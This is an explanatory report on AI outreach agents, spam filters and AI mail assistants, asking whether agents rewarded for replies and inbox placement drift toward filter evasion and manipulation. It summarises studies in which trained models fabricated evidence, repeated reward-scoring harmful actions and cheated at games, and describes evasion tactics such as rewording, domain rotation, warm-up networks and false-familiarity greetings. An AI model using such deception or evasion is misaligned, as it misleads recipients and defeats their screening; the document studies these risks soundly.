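# Automated outreach agents and AI gatekeepers: do senders rewarded for replies learn to evade filters and manipulate recipients?

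## How unsolicited outreach is sent, screened and automated

Unsolicited outreach is email that a business, publicist or charity sends to people who did not ask for it, in the hope of a sale, press coverage or a donation. The practice is nearly as old as email. In 1978 Gary Thuerk advertised a computer company's product presentation to several hundred users of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and received a reprimand. Sending email has stayed cheap, and much of the burden of an unwanted message falls on the recipient. Mailbox providers such as Google and Microsoft therefore screen incoming mail automatically before anyone reads it.

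Language models have changed how people send and receive unsolicited messages. Companies now use outreach agents, which are AI systems that find recipients, write and send them unsolicited messages, and handle the replies with little human involvement. Recipients have begun to let AI systems sort, shorten and answer their mail. A gatekeeper is any automated system that decides whether, where or in what form a message reaches a person, such as a spam filter or an AI assistant. Companies commonly judge outreach by how many messages reach the inbox and how many draw a reply. Both numbers can rise because the outreach has improved, or because the sender has evaded filters or manipulated recipients.

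### One message, from list to inbox

*I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, a blog post by a software developer called JayJay, describes the early steps of automated outreach from the recipient's side. JayJay had left a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread where people talk about their current projects. The comment was about JayJay's database program, DB Pro, and mentioned that two users had cancelled their subscriptions to a rival product after switching. Two outreach agents picked it out from more than a thousand comments in the thread, read the DB Pro website, found an email address and wrote to it.

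Finding an address was the first step. Senders without such an agent buy lists, copy addresses from websites, or guess how a company usually forms them from first and last names. The agents then drafted the messages, which once took a person some minutes per recipient. One agent, signing itself Razzlo, named six competing products and offered a $20 research brief on the market, delivered in 48 hours, with no follow-up messages. The other, working for a company called Organ, quoted JayJay's remark about the cancelled subscriptions, compared it with the 40% discount on the DB Pro site, and asked whether the discount was a substitute for marketing that JayJay had no time to do.

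When a message arrives, the recipient's email provider checks whether the sending server has permission to use the sender's domain name, the part of the address after the @ sign. The spam filter then refuses the message, accepts it into the main inbox, or diverts it to a spam folder or a side folder such as Gmail's Promotions tab. Inbox placement is the share of sent messages that land in the main inbox. It differs from delivery because a message in the spam folder also counts as delivered. The sender isn't told which folder a message went to.

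After that, an AI assistant may rank the message, replace its opening lines with a summary, or draft an answer. The recipient then replies, ignores the message or complains. JayJay found the two emails relevant, brief and open about their origin, but still objected that the sender could produce them with little effort while a person had to spend time reading them.

### What an outreach agent does and what it can measure

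Vendors often sell outreach agents as "AI SDRs", after the sales development representatives who traditionally do this work. IBM's *Beyond automation* describes the job, though IBM itself markets such tools. The agent picks companies that seem likely to buy, fills in their records from outside sources, writes to each one, answers common questions about the product or its price, and books a meeting with a human salesperson for anyone who shows interest. If the first email gets no answer, the agent tries a different angle, and it continues until the prospect responds or becomes a lower priority. Someone who opens an email without answering might next get a text or a LinkedIn message. IBM says such a system can handle thousands of prospects at once.

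To do any of this well the agent needs to know what happened to its messages, and what it can know is patchy.

| Result | How the sender learns of it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bounce | The receiving server returns an error | A message diverted to spam returns no error |
| Open | An invisible image in the message loads from the sender's server | Some mail programs load images whether or not anyone reads the message |
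| Click | The link passes through the sender's server on the way to its destination | Security software also follows links, to check them |
| Reply | It arrives | "Stop writing to me" is also a reply |
| Meeting booked | An entry appears in the salesperson's calendar | Meetings are rare, so the evidence builds up slowly |
| Inbox placement | The sender includes its own test mailboxes at Gmail, Outlook and elsewhere, and looks at where each copy lands | A test mailbox lacks a real person's history of reading and deleting |

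The table includes no measure of whether recipients were glad to get the message. Complaints come closest, but providers share incomplete data on them, often only totals, and most annoyed recipients delete the message instead of complaining.

One or more of these results serves as the reward, which is what an agent, or the people tuning it, tries to increase. IBM describes agents that refine their messaging, timing and targeting from performance data without manual analysis. It says they often improve response rates and deliverability (how reliably mail reaches the inbox), but gives no figures for either. It also doesn't explain how the refining works. Software might pick the best performer among several drafts that a person has approved, a manager might rewrite the model's instructions after looking at the week's numbers, or a developer might train the model on the results, so that whatever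 preceded a reply becomes more likely next time. All three methods favour the kinds of messages that scored well, but the choice of method matters because it affects how far the agent can drift from anything a person has read.

### Why honest and dishonest mail meet the same filter

Spam is usually defined as unsolicited email sent in bulk, whether or not it is deceptive. This includes truthful advertising from a reputable firm but excludes a fraudulent email written for a single victim. Email providers use a looser definition, mail that their users do not want. CAN-SPAM, the 2003 US federal law on commercial email, permits unsolicited advertising that meets certain conditions. A message can therefore be spam by one of these standards but not by another.

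Outreach agents make it harder to define "bulk". Mass mailings used to be recognizable because they consisted of thousands of near-identical copies. An agent can write a different and accurate observation to every person it finds, as JayJay points out, but each message is still disposable to the sender. Personal detail used to be weak evidence that somebody had taken trouble over a message, and now it is hardly evidence at all.

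A lawful sales email can look much like a phishing attempt, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted party to obtain money or passwords. Both come from a stranger and ask for a click or an answer, perhaps soon, and both may mention the recipient's employer and recent work. They differ in the sender's intention and in facts outside the message, such as whether the company exists and will deliver what it offers. A filter cannot check these directly, so it uses the text, the links, the sending domain and the sender reputation, a running score that the provider computes from what earlier recipients did with mail from the same source.

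So the provider runs both messages through the same tests and accepts some error. A false positive occurs when a gatekeeper blocks or hides a message that the recipient wanted, and the person affected often never finds out. Fraud therefore harms honest senders too, and they have a motive to learn what the filter measures that is not in itself disreputable.

### The assistants on offer at the end of 2026

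A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted. An AI mail assistant is a language model that reads, summarises, ranks or answers messages for the recipient, usually after the filter has let them through. Gmail's AI Inbox, a page of suggested to-dos and topic summaries, draws only on the Primary tab and leaves out spam, Promotions and Social, according to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*. A sales email filed under Promotions therefore never becomes a to-do. Touil (2026) reports in *Gmail AI Inbox Bundles Newsletters for One-Click Archiving* that AI Inbox now has a separate place for such mail, where business users can clear away newsletters and promotions in groups.

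Within the Primary tab, the assistant has to identify which senders matter to the user. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, lists some of the signals it uses: people the user emails often, people in the user's contacts, and relationships inferred from message content. A stranger initially meets neither of the first two criteria. Message content is the only listed signal that a sender can shape by wording alone, so it is the obvious one to target, although the announcement does not indicate how much weight it carries.

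These features reach far fewer people than the filter does. Google says Gmail has 3 billion users, and its spam filter screens mail for all of them. Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that AI Inbox went to paid accounts in Workspace, Google's business suite, only in October 2026, and only in the United States and in English. AI search has spread faster. Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) announced a feature for business customers that answers questions from the contents of their mail, and by September Google was extending it to paying users of English-language Gmail in most countries.

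Microsoft's Copilot goes further in one respect, since it can prioritize every message that arrives in Outlook. *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* (2026) explains that it marks each one as high, normal or low priority and gives a reason, and that users can name topics to raise or lower. On command, Copilot will also archive mail, delete it, mark it as junk or set up a rule for future messages. Microsoft says Copilot asks for confirmation only when an action affects more than five emails. Of these actions, a rule matters most to a persistent sender, because one instruction from an irritated recipient can dispose of every later follow-up.

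With Apple's AI features on, Apple Mail shows a short summary under each unread email in place of its first lines and moves time-sensitive messages to the top, according to Apple's user guide. Salespeople take great care over the first line of a cold email, but these recipients may not see it before they decide, based on the AI summary, whether to open the message. The software also suggests replies, and since this autumn it can imitate the user's writing style, a change that Apple (2026) announced in June. On the iPhone, users can ask Siri to summarise a message or delete everything from a given sender, though the new Siri is not available in the European Union or China, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*.

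Independent agents connect to a mailbox from outside and typically do more on their own initiative. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email on command. Muse drafts and sends messages once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, guards against actions the user has not approved (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). OpenAI followed within weeks with "dots", always-on agents that work through whatever apps the user connects, and in October it let users of every ChatGPT plan link their iCloud mail to catch up on their inbox (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). That same month, Anthropic opened a preview of a similar proactive agent, Claude Duet. Its Claude models could already draft, send and organise mail in Microsoft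 accounts (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026), and paying customers can add Claude directly to Outlook.

Some of these companies also supply tools to senders. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI's templates for business customers include a "Lead Outreach Agent". It researches and scores people who have already contacted a company and drafts follow-up emails to them. This isn't cold outreach, but it requires much the same skills.

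In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes having three AI assistants read his inbox: Muse, a ChatGPT dot and Claude Duet. Each sends him a morning summary of important mail. He also built a constantly updated checklist in Muse of messages that need an answer. He checked the inbox himself at first but became comfortable giving up control after a few months, and he suggests that anyone who has not heard from him should blame the agent. He still rejects every reply the agents draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name.

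Siegler is an enthusiast, and his experience does not show how ordinary users behave. He reports that the agents are very good at cutting through noise and spam, but he has largely stopped looking at his inbox, so he would have trouble noticing what they missed. A sender's message can pass the spam filter, land in the main inbox, count as a success in every placement test, and still never come to his attention.

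### Getting through, misleading people and breaking the law

Arguments about automated outreach often conflate whether a message gets past the gatekeeper, whether it misleads the recipient, and whether it is lawful. A charity's lawful appeal can end up in the spam folder, while a fraudster using a stolen account with a good reputation can reach the main inbox. The two emails that JayJay reproduces got through, and both said that an AI agent had sent them, but the reproduced text lacks the postal address and opt-out notice that CAN-SPAM requires of commercial email. A footer may have been lost in copying, or the law may not apply to these senders. Even so, honest, well-targeted email may fail to meet legal requirements that a generic mass mailing meets.

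A sender evades a gatekeeper by changing what it measures about a message without making the message more wanted. In the mid-2000s, spammers put their text inside images so that filters could not analyse the words. A sender today might spread one mailing over dozens of new domains so that no single domain collects many complaints. Removing uninterested people from the list also reduces complaints, but it is not evasion, because the remaining mail is more welcome. Personalisation is harder to classify. Writing each message afresh defeats a filter that looks for identical copies, but it may also make the message more useful to the recipient. An observer who saw only a rise in inbox placement could not tell whether the messages were more wanted or had evaded the filter.

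Manipulation means getting a recipient to respond through false beliefs or pressure that they would reject if they saw how it worked. A clear example is beginning the subject line of a first message with "Re:" to suggest an earlier conversation. The email from Organ's agent is closer to the border. It treated having happy customers and offering a discount as a contradiction, and asked about it in a way that a founder would find hard to ignore. JayJay recognized the technique and thought the premise was not entirely fair, but still called it a decent cold email. By this definition, the email was persuasion, at least for JayJay.

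An agent rewarded for inbox placement and replies earns the same credit whether it reaches the inbox through evasion or relevance, and whether it wins a reply with a trick or a good offer. Views differ on what this leads to. One view is that such agents will learn to evade filters and deceive people, because those are often the easiest ways to raise the numbers. A second is that modern filters track recipients' wishes closely enough to make sending wanted mail the easiest way into the inbox. A third is that the outcome depends on the price of sending, the value of a reply and the penalty for abuse, whatever the agents are able to learn.

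## The case that rewarded agents will learn to evade and manipulate

The argument that outreach agents will drift into evasion and manipulation has four premises, and none of them concerns what the agent wants.

1. The reward counts inbox placement and replies, and leaves out whether the recipient gained anything from the message.
2. Some messages earn a higher reward because they evade the filter or manipulate the reader.
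3. The search through possible messages is wide enough to come across them.
4. Nothing in the reward takes away as much as these messages gain.

If all four hold, any process that keeps what scores well will tend to keep evasive and manipulative messages.

### An invented campaign

In this invented example, a company sends 10,000 copies of each of three versions of a sales email. The plain version describes the product. The reworded version makes the same offer but avoids phrases that the spam filter associates with junk. The familiar version adds the opening line "Good to see you again last month" to the reworded text, though the sender has never met the recipients.

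| Version | Share reaching the main inbox | Replies per message in the inbox | Replies per message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Reworded | 85% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Familiar | 85% | 4% | 3.4% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so the company gets 140 replies from the plain version, 170 from the reworded one and 340 from the familiar one. Software that records only replies keeps the familiar version and drops the others. Rewording the plain version is evasion, since the people who saw the email were no more likely to reply. Adding the false greeting is manipulation because it gains replies by misleading those people, which doesn't depend on getting more emails past the filter.

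### What the reward counts

A sales director might object that companies want revenue, and that a prospect who discovers the lie on the first call will not buy. Some vendors let customers use better measures than raw replies. According to Instantly, which sells cold-email software, users of its rival Smartlead can choose the winning version of an email by positive replies. AiSDR's *How to Train AI for Sales Emails That Convert* (2026) recommends judging emails by how many meetings they produce and how fast deals close, as well as by reply rate.

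Counting only positive replies is a limited fix. Even if every reply to the reworded email were friendly, the familiar version would still score higher unless more than half of its replies were hostile. People who think they have forgotten a meeting are probably more embarrassed than angry. Counting meetings has a similar weakness. chiefmartec's *Could you have AI sales agents that buyers would actually appreciate* points out that an agent optimising for meetings will book them even when the buyer would rather get what they need without one.

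Completed sales would be a better measure, but they are rare. Meta had this problem in advertising. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on clicks, which they call a proxy for purchases, because purchases were too sparse to give a steady signal. Cold email has even less data. In *Please fix A/B auto optimizing*, a post on Instantly's feedback board, a customer complains that the software optimises only for "vanity metrics" (opens and replies) and asks Instantly to use sales opportunities instead.

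The objection narrows the premise, so the argument applies best to firms that send mail in volume and pick winning messages within days. A firm that has a few hundred possible buyers and waits to see which deals close has a reward much closer to what its customers want.

### Whether tricks score higher

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to play prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each had three messages and a fixed list of evidence with which to convince another model, the juror, to convict. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the score was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the models fabricated about one claim per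 game at the start of training and more than six after 100 training steps.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which tactics succeeded, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions used. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly correlated with success. Logical argument also correlated with success, and the reward did not distinguish it from these tactics. The juror was a model, and a courtroom differs from an inbox, but counting replies also fails to distinguish logical argument from manipulation. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also found that misrepresentation rose in simulated sales.

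Evidence from human readers comes from headlines. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes fine-tuning a model on the results of A/B tests, in which a publisher shows different headlines to randomly chosen readers. The share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, by the marketing professor Sudhir (2026), appears to describe the same project and reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. Sudhir calls fine-tuning on test results the standard solution for such content and lists email subject lines among the uses.

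The best objection comes from the same headline research. When the researchers gave the model tested hypotheses about why readers click, it produced less clickbait, and human judges preferred its headlines by 38% to 31.5%. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) likewise concludes that a model can make headlines more engaging while a separate control limits clickbait. Perhaps a crude search finds tricks first, and a better one would find methods that don't rely on them.

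This rules out the strong claim that deception beats every honest alternative. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that some tricks beat the honest messages tried so far, which the headline results support. Those results don't measure evasion, which depends on whether rewording a message still changes how a modern filter classifies it. Tests of rewritten spam address that question.

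### How wide the search is

Much outreach software chooses from a small set of possible messages, and does it badly. Instantly's *AI SDR Technical Breakdown* (2026) recommends testing up to 26 predefined variants and restricting what the model may write, for example by forbidding it to claim market leadership. If none of the variants falsely implies that the sender knows the recipient, the test cannot select that tactic.

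The samples can be tiny too. The customer on the feedback board says Instantly shut variants off after 20 emails. Instantly reports an average reply rate of 3.43% for business cold email, and at that rate a variant sent 20 times has about an even chance of getting no replies. Kath Pay, an email marketing specialist quoted in EMARKETER's *AI can optimize email campaigns*, says many tests stop too early or use too small an audience.

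In the invented campaign, distinguishing a reply rate of 3.4% from one of 1.7% takes about 1,300 messages per version by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Distinguishing 1.7% from 1.4% takes about 27,000. With 10,000 copies of each version, the company would reliably notice that false familiarity works but would probably miss the benefit of rewording. If it also measured placement with test mailboxes, it could detect the difference between 70% and 85% with around 120 copies of each version, or somewhat more in practice because mailboxes at one provider tend to produce the same result. So a sender that watches only replies is more likely to stumble on manipulation than on evasion, and placement testing removes much of that difference.

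Noise slows selection, but over many small tests the version that tends to draw more replies still wins more often than it loses. A language model also does not need trial and error to arrive at false familiarity, because salespeople have used it for decades and a model trained on their emails can produce it in a first draft. The narrow search in today's simpler products is a good reason to expect slow or patchy drift in them. That reason is weaker for agents that write every message afresh and for vendors that pool results across customers.

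### What counts against a trick

Deceived recipients complain, complaints damage the sender's reputation, and some tricks are illegal. But these penalties are hard to include when comparing one message with another.

In the invented campaign, the familiar version earns 17 more replies per 1,000 messages than the reworded one. If it also draws one more spam complaint per 1,000, that complaint would have to do as much harm as losing 17 replies to cancel the gain. A tester that counts only replies gives complaints no weight. If all three versions go out from the same domains, complaints about the familiar version's false greeting reduce inbox placement for all three, and the familiar version still ranks first.

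Spreading mail over many domains weakens the penalty further. Instantly recommends sending at most 30 emails a day from each mailbox and rotating the volume across secondary domains. It does advise pausing when inbox placement falls below 80%. In the example, that rule would stop the honest plain email, which has 70% placement, and let the false one continue, because it has 85%.

The strongest reply to this argument is that a company could put the penalty into the reward itself. Wei and colleagues deducted points whenever a judging model detected a dishonest or coercive tactic. After 200 training steps, the average number of such tactics per game had fallen by more than half, though the penalties reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. They also limited the gain in persuasiveness to about a quarter, whereas training on persuasion alone had raised the smaller model's effect on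 the sceptical juror from 0.49 to 0.86. Adding honest examples written by a stronger model improved this trade-off.

Wei and colleagues gave the models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, which helped at first, but the effect faded as training on persuasion continued. The models sometimes identified a tactic as prohibited in their written reasoning and then used it anyway. A vendor that tells its agent to be honest but rewards it for replies should expect it to be dishonest at least some of the time to get them. A vendor that also rewards honesty can get much more of it, so the fourth premise describes a choice that companies could make differently.

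### Selection without intent

This argument doesn't depend on whether the agent means to deceive. The software in the invented campaign compares three numbers and has no record of whether the meeting took place.

A false claim written by a language model may not be a lie, because the model may not recognise it as false. Wei and colleagues showed models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. Models from later in training were worse at recognising the fabrications, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the persuasion task. The researchers then trained models to detect fabrication with near-perfect accuracy, but this barely changed the number of dishonest and coercive tactics the models used.

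Selection can therefore happen wherever a person or program keeps what scored well. In outreach, that could be in a model's weights, in automatic tests of message variants, in an agent's notes, or among vendors who copy each other.

Training the weights changes the model itself, so a trick it learns can reappear in messages to new recipients. Meta has used this method in live advertising. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of Facebook ads that differed only in their text, trained a scoring model to predict which would get more clicks, and trained the ad-writing model to write text that scored well. In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The study mainly measured clicks, views and the number of ads created, so it cannot show whether the text became less honest. Advertisers also had to approve each version before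 it ran. Jiang and colleagues say the method could easily extend to personalised email. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) reports that Angelopoulos and colleagues had already done something similar for subject lines, fine-tuning models on A/B tests and getting more clicks than human writers did.

Automatic testing changes which messages go out without changing the model. Airship's *Intelligent Rollouts* (2026) describes a marketing tool that uses a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that shifts traffic during the campaign towards whichever version is performing best. Instantly (2025) advertises an option that picks a winning version by replies, clicks or opens and pauses the rest. Automatic testing is the most clearly documented form of selection in commercial outreach and the easiest to inspect, because a manager can read the winning email.

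An agent's notes on its past actions are harder to supervise. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models hand-written records of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 cases covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time repeated what had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the records, none of the models did so. In a separate simulation, a service agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Telling agents to treat their memories only as references reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

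Shao and colleagues chose the histories, so their figures do not show how often an agent would accumulate such notes by itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. Models played ten rounds of the word game Wordle with memory carried over between rounds, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated. They often needed several rounds to discover the trick, but almost always used it again afterwards.

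It is unclear how many outreach agents keep such notes. AiSDR (2026) advertises a memory layer that builds new campaigns from the history of old ones, while Warmly, another vendor, says most tools have no memory of what worked last month. Warmly sells a competing product, but if it is right, this route matters less today than the research suggests.

Copying can spread a trick to agents that never learned it themselves. Reply.io's *A/B test messaging at scale* tells users to disable losing variants and save the winners as templates for every future sequence. Reply.io's *2026 Guide* to avoiding AI spam filters offers a free playbook based on more than 50 million emails. A rival that adopts a phrase from such a playbook does not receive the complaints the phrase caused. There is little direct evidence that vendors copy tricks from each other. Instantly and Smartlead both offer automatic rewording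 to avoid spam filters, but they could have developed it independently.

### What vendors advertise

Some vendors advertise filter evasion. SalesHive's *B2B Email Marketing* lists a "Spam Filter Evasion Engine" that flags trigger words, looks for spam-like sentence structure and compares drafts with updates to filters. SalesHive also says its tools help businesses "outsmart filters". Nooks' *How AI Sequencing Solves the B2B Deliverability Crisis* (2026) describes background agents that track opens and replies to optimise "the exact phrasing that gets past the algorithms".

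These pages are good evidence of what vendors think customers will pay for, but not of what works. Nooks says that writing each email from scratch gives filters no pattern to find, while Instantly warns that filters detect patterns in fully generated emails. Much of the advice is harmless. Reply.io's guide calls bypassing AI filters "mission-critical", but mostly recommends relevant messages, clean lists and easy opt-outs. Nooks argues that irrelevant templates give buyers a bad experience as well as hurting deliverability.

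Instantly's warm-up service is harder to defend. Its network of more than 4.2 million accounts exchanges messages with a customer's new domain, marks them as important and moves them out of spam, which builds the domain's reputation before any prospect receives a message. People designed this form of evasion and sell it openly, with no learning agent involved.

It is not publicly known whether any outreach vendor trains model weights on inbox placement. AiSDR describes training AI on a company's best emails, but that could mean adjusting the weights or putting examples in the instructions. The components for such training already exist. Instantly runs automated placement tests, and Meta's method requires little more than pairs of texts with a measured result for each.

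## The case that filters make wanted mail the cheapest way in

Many people who work on email delivery would expect the familiar version of the invented email to fail, however many replies it drew in its first week. They think a modern filter gives more weight to the sender's record and the recipients' reactions than to the words, so clever wording gains little and each unwanted message makes the sender's next one less likely to arrive. Over time, the easiest way into the inbox would be to send mail that people want, so an agent rewarded for inbox placement ought to drift towards sending relevant mail.

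Bird's *Email Deliverability Best Practices for Gmail*, a guide from an email software company, says nearly identical emails from two senders can get very different results in Gmail because one sender's recipients open and answer them while the other's delete them or complain. Spam Resource's *ISP Deliverability Guide* (2024), from Al Iverson's long-running blog on email delivery, warns that senders whose recipients did not ask for the mail, or seldom read it, will not reliably reach the Gmail inbox. Unspam Email's *2025 Email Deliverability Benchmark Report* (2026) found that scores based on a message's content no longer predicted where it would land. Rewording may still help a particular message, but it would take a controlled test to show that.

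These writers observe the filters from outside, and Bird and Unspam Email sell email tools. Google confirms part of their account in its *Email sender guidelines*, which state that frequent spam reports make a domain's future messages more likely to land in spam, and that mail from the recipient's contacts is less likely to land there. But the guidelines also state that Google does not track open rates, which seems to conflict with the practitioners' emphasis on opening and reading. Google may mean only the open rates that senders measure with invisible images. Either way, the evidence that complaints affect filtering is stronger than the evidence that reading habits do.

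### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

A filter can keep a record of a sender only if it can identify the sender. Email originally had no way to verify senders, so anyone could put any address in the From line. Three checks now help do this, each using information that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. Every message carries a return address for bounces, which the reader normally doesn't see. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in that address and checks whether the connecting server is on it. A pass proves that the server had permission to use the return address, but SPF doesn't check the From line, which can name somebody else. Legitimate mail can also fail the check when someone forwards it, because the forwarding server isn't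 on the list.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs a message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the signing domain has published. A pass proves that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the one in the From line, and anyone who obtains a signed message can send copies to other people with the signature intact.

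DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects the other two checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy on whether receivers should do nothing about messages that fail, send them to spam, or reject them. Gmail requires bulk senders to have a DMARC policy, but that policy can be to do nothing.

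A DMARC pass therefore shows that the domain in the From line authorised the message. It doesn't show that the domain belongs to the company the reader has in mind, that the message is true, or that anybody wants it. A fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can set up all three checks correctly and pass them every time.

Even this narrow guarantee can fail. By default, DMARC accepts a subdomain as a match for the main domain, so a careless SPF record on one subdomain can let an outsider impersonate the whole organisation. *Weak Subdomain SPF Lets 79,000 Domains Be Spoofed Past DMARC* (Touil, 2026) reports a study that found this weakness in 79,000 families of domains. Other abusers send mail under a legitimate identity. One phisher used 570 free trials of the course platform LearnWorlds to send 13,000 fake YouTube copyright notices from the platform's own servers (Touil, 2026, *Phisher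 Abuses LearnWorlds Trials to Send 13,000 Fake Notices*).

Authentication is good for tracking which domain sent a message. Spamhaus, which compiles widely used lists of bad senders, explains in *Email Deliverability 101* that the three checks let a filter trust more data than the address of the connecting server, and base reputation on it. Once a sender can't easily deny that mail came from its domain, complaints about one message can count against later ones.

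### How a sender gains and loses standing

A new domain has no sending record, and Google advises building one slowly, starting with a small volume to people likely to be interested and raising it gradually while watching for errors and complaints. Suddenly doubling the volume can lead Gmail to limit the sending rate or lower the domain's reputation. Gmail tracks volume and feedback for both the domain and the server's IP address, so companies that share an IP address share some of each other's reputation.

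When some recipients press the spam button, the domain's reputation falls, and Gmail sends more of its later mail to spam, including mail to people who never complained. Fewer people then see the messages, so fewer can reply. Recipients who move a message out of the spam folder help the domain's reputation. Google says improvements in the complaint rate can take time to affect how it classifies the mail.

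Senders see little of this directly. Gmail used to show them a reputation score but has retired it, according to Mailgun's *How to Troubleshoot Gmail Deliverability With No Reputation Score*. Yahoo offers more detail on complaints. Resend's *Deliverability guides* describe a Yahoo service that tells senders each time a recipient marks their mail as spam, so they can stop writing to that person. A vendor could also use these reports to subtract complaints from its agent's reward, at least for mail to Yahoo addresses.

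Spam traps are email addresses that exist to expose mail sent without permission, and they catch senders without anyone having to complain. Some have never belonged to a person and sit on web pages where address-harvesting software will find them. Others are addresses their owners abandoned long ago. Nobody at such an address asked for the message, so its wording makes no difference. Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines* identify bought, rented and harvested lists as the most common source of trap hits, and hits as one of the fastest ways onto a blocklist, a shared list of senders that receivers may refuse. An agent that researches each recipient, as the two that wrote to JayJay did, probably hits fewer traps than a sender with a bought list, because traps penalize careless targeting much more than manipulation.

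### The bulk-sender rules

These expectations were mostly advice until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo made many of them requirements. Microsoft followed in May 2025. The table draws on Google's guidelines and *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Yahoo's answers to senders, Egressif's *Sender Requirements* (a vendor's summary, used for Yahoo's limit), and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

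| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail covered | To personal Gmail accounts | To Yahoo Mail and AOL | To Outlook.com and its other consumer services |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain that sends close to 5,000 messages or more in a day | Yahoo publishes no threshold | A domain that sends 5,000 messages or more |
| Authentication | SPF or DKIM for everyone; both plus DMARC for bulk senders | SPF or DKIM for everyone; stricter for bulk senders | SPF, DKIM and DMARC for bulk senders |
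| Complaint rate | Below 0.1% advised; senders should never reach 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No figure in the authentication rules |
| One-click unsubscribe | Bulk marketing mail | Marketing mail | Not part of the authentication rules |

A complaint rate of 0.3% is three complaints per 1,000 messages. Google says rates above 0.1% already hurt a bulk sender's placement, and the harm grows from 0.3%. The formal penalty above 0.3% is that Google will not help the sender with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. The penalty for failing authentication is more immediate, since Gmail may delay the message, reject it or send it to spam. Spam Resource (2026) gives the same 0.1% target in a July post on Google's newer advice to senders.

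Enforcement has become stricter. Google announced that it would increase both temporary and permanent rejections from November 2025, and Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) describes the earlier enforcement as piecemeal and selective. Microsoft's own account of its rules is less clear. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says that bulk mail that fails the requirements goes to the junk folder first and may be rejected later. But *What are the Microsoft Outlook sender requirements?* says that Microsoft dropped the junk-folder stage before the rules took effect and that senders should expect immediate rejection.

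The most important gap for business outreach is that Google's sender guidelines don't apply to mail sent to Workspace accounts. Google supplies these accounts to companies, so they are the mailboxes a sales agent wants to reach. Workspace also has spam filters, but the 0.1% and 0.3% limits apply only to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts.

Strict rules can also stop wanted mail. From 6 to 9 November 2026, Microsoft's free email service refused some messages from business domains. Heaton (2026) reports in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* that independent tests found a missing DMARC record triggered the refusals, but Microsoft blamed a faulty update to its spam rules and withdrew it. Senders received an error message, but the intended recipients were not notified. Gmail inbox placement fell more gradually, from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57%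 in the third, according to data from the deliverability company Validity that Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*. We can't tell from these two percentages whether Gmail caught more unwanted mail or misfiled more wanted mail.

### Complaints in the invented campaign

The invented campaign had no complaints. Suppose now that each version goes out from its own domain, and that 0.6% of the people who find the familiar version in their inbox report it as spam, a rate twice Google's ceiling. Of the first 10,000 copies, 8,500 reach the inbox and draw 340 replies and 51 complaints. Google doesn't publish how much a given complaint rate lowers inbox placement, so assume it drops to 20%.

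| Version | Share reaching the main inbox | Replies per message in the inbox | Replies per message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 85% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Familiar, first mailing | 85% | 4% | 3.4% |
| Familiar, later mailings | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

The reworded version now pulls ahead after three mailings of 10,000, with 510 replies to the familiar version's 500, and the gap then widens by 90 replies a mailing. This result doesn't require placement to fall as far as 20%. The false greeting doubles the reply rate, so the familiar version eventually loses whenever complaints cut its placement by more than half, to below 42.5%.

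The company may not notice its mistake. Software that picks a winner after the first mailing will choose the familiar version, because the penalty has not yet taken effect. On a shared domain, the familiar version stays ahead even afterwards, by 0.8% to 0.4%, and the company would discover the mistake only by comparing its total replies with those of earlier months.

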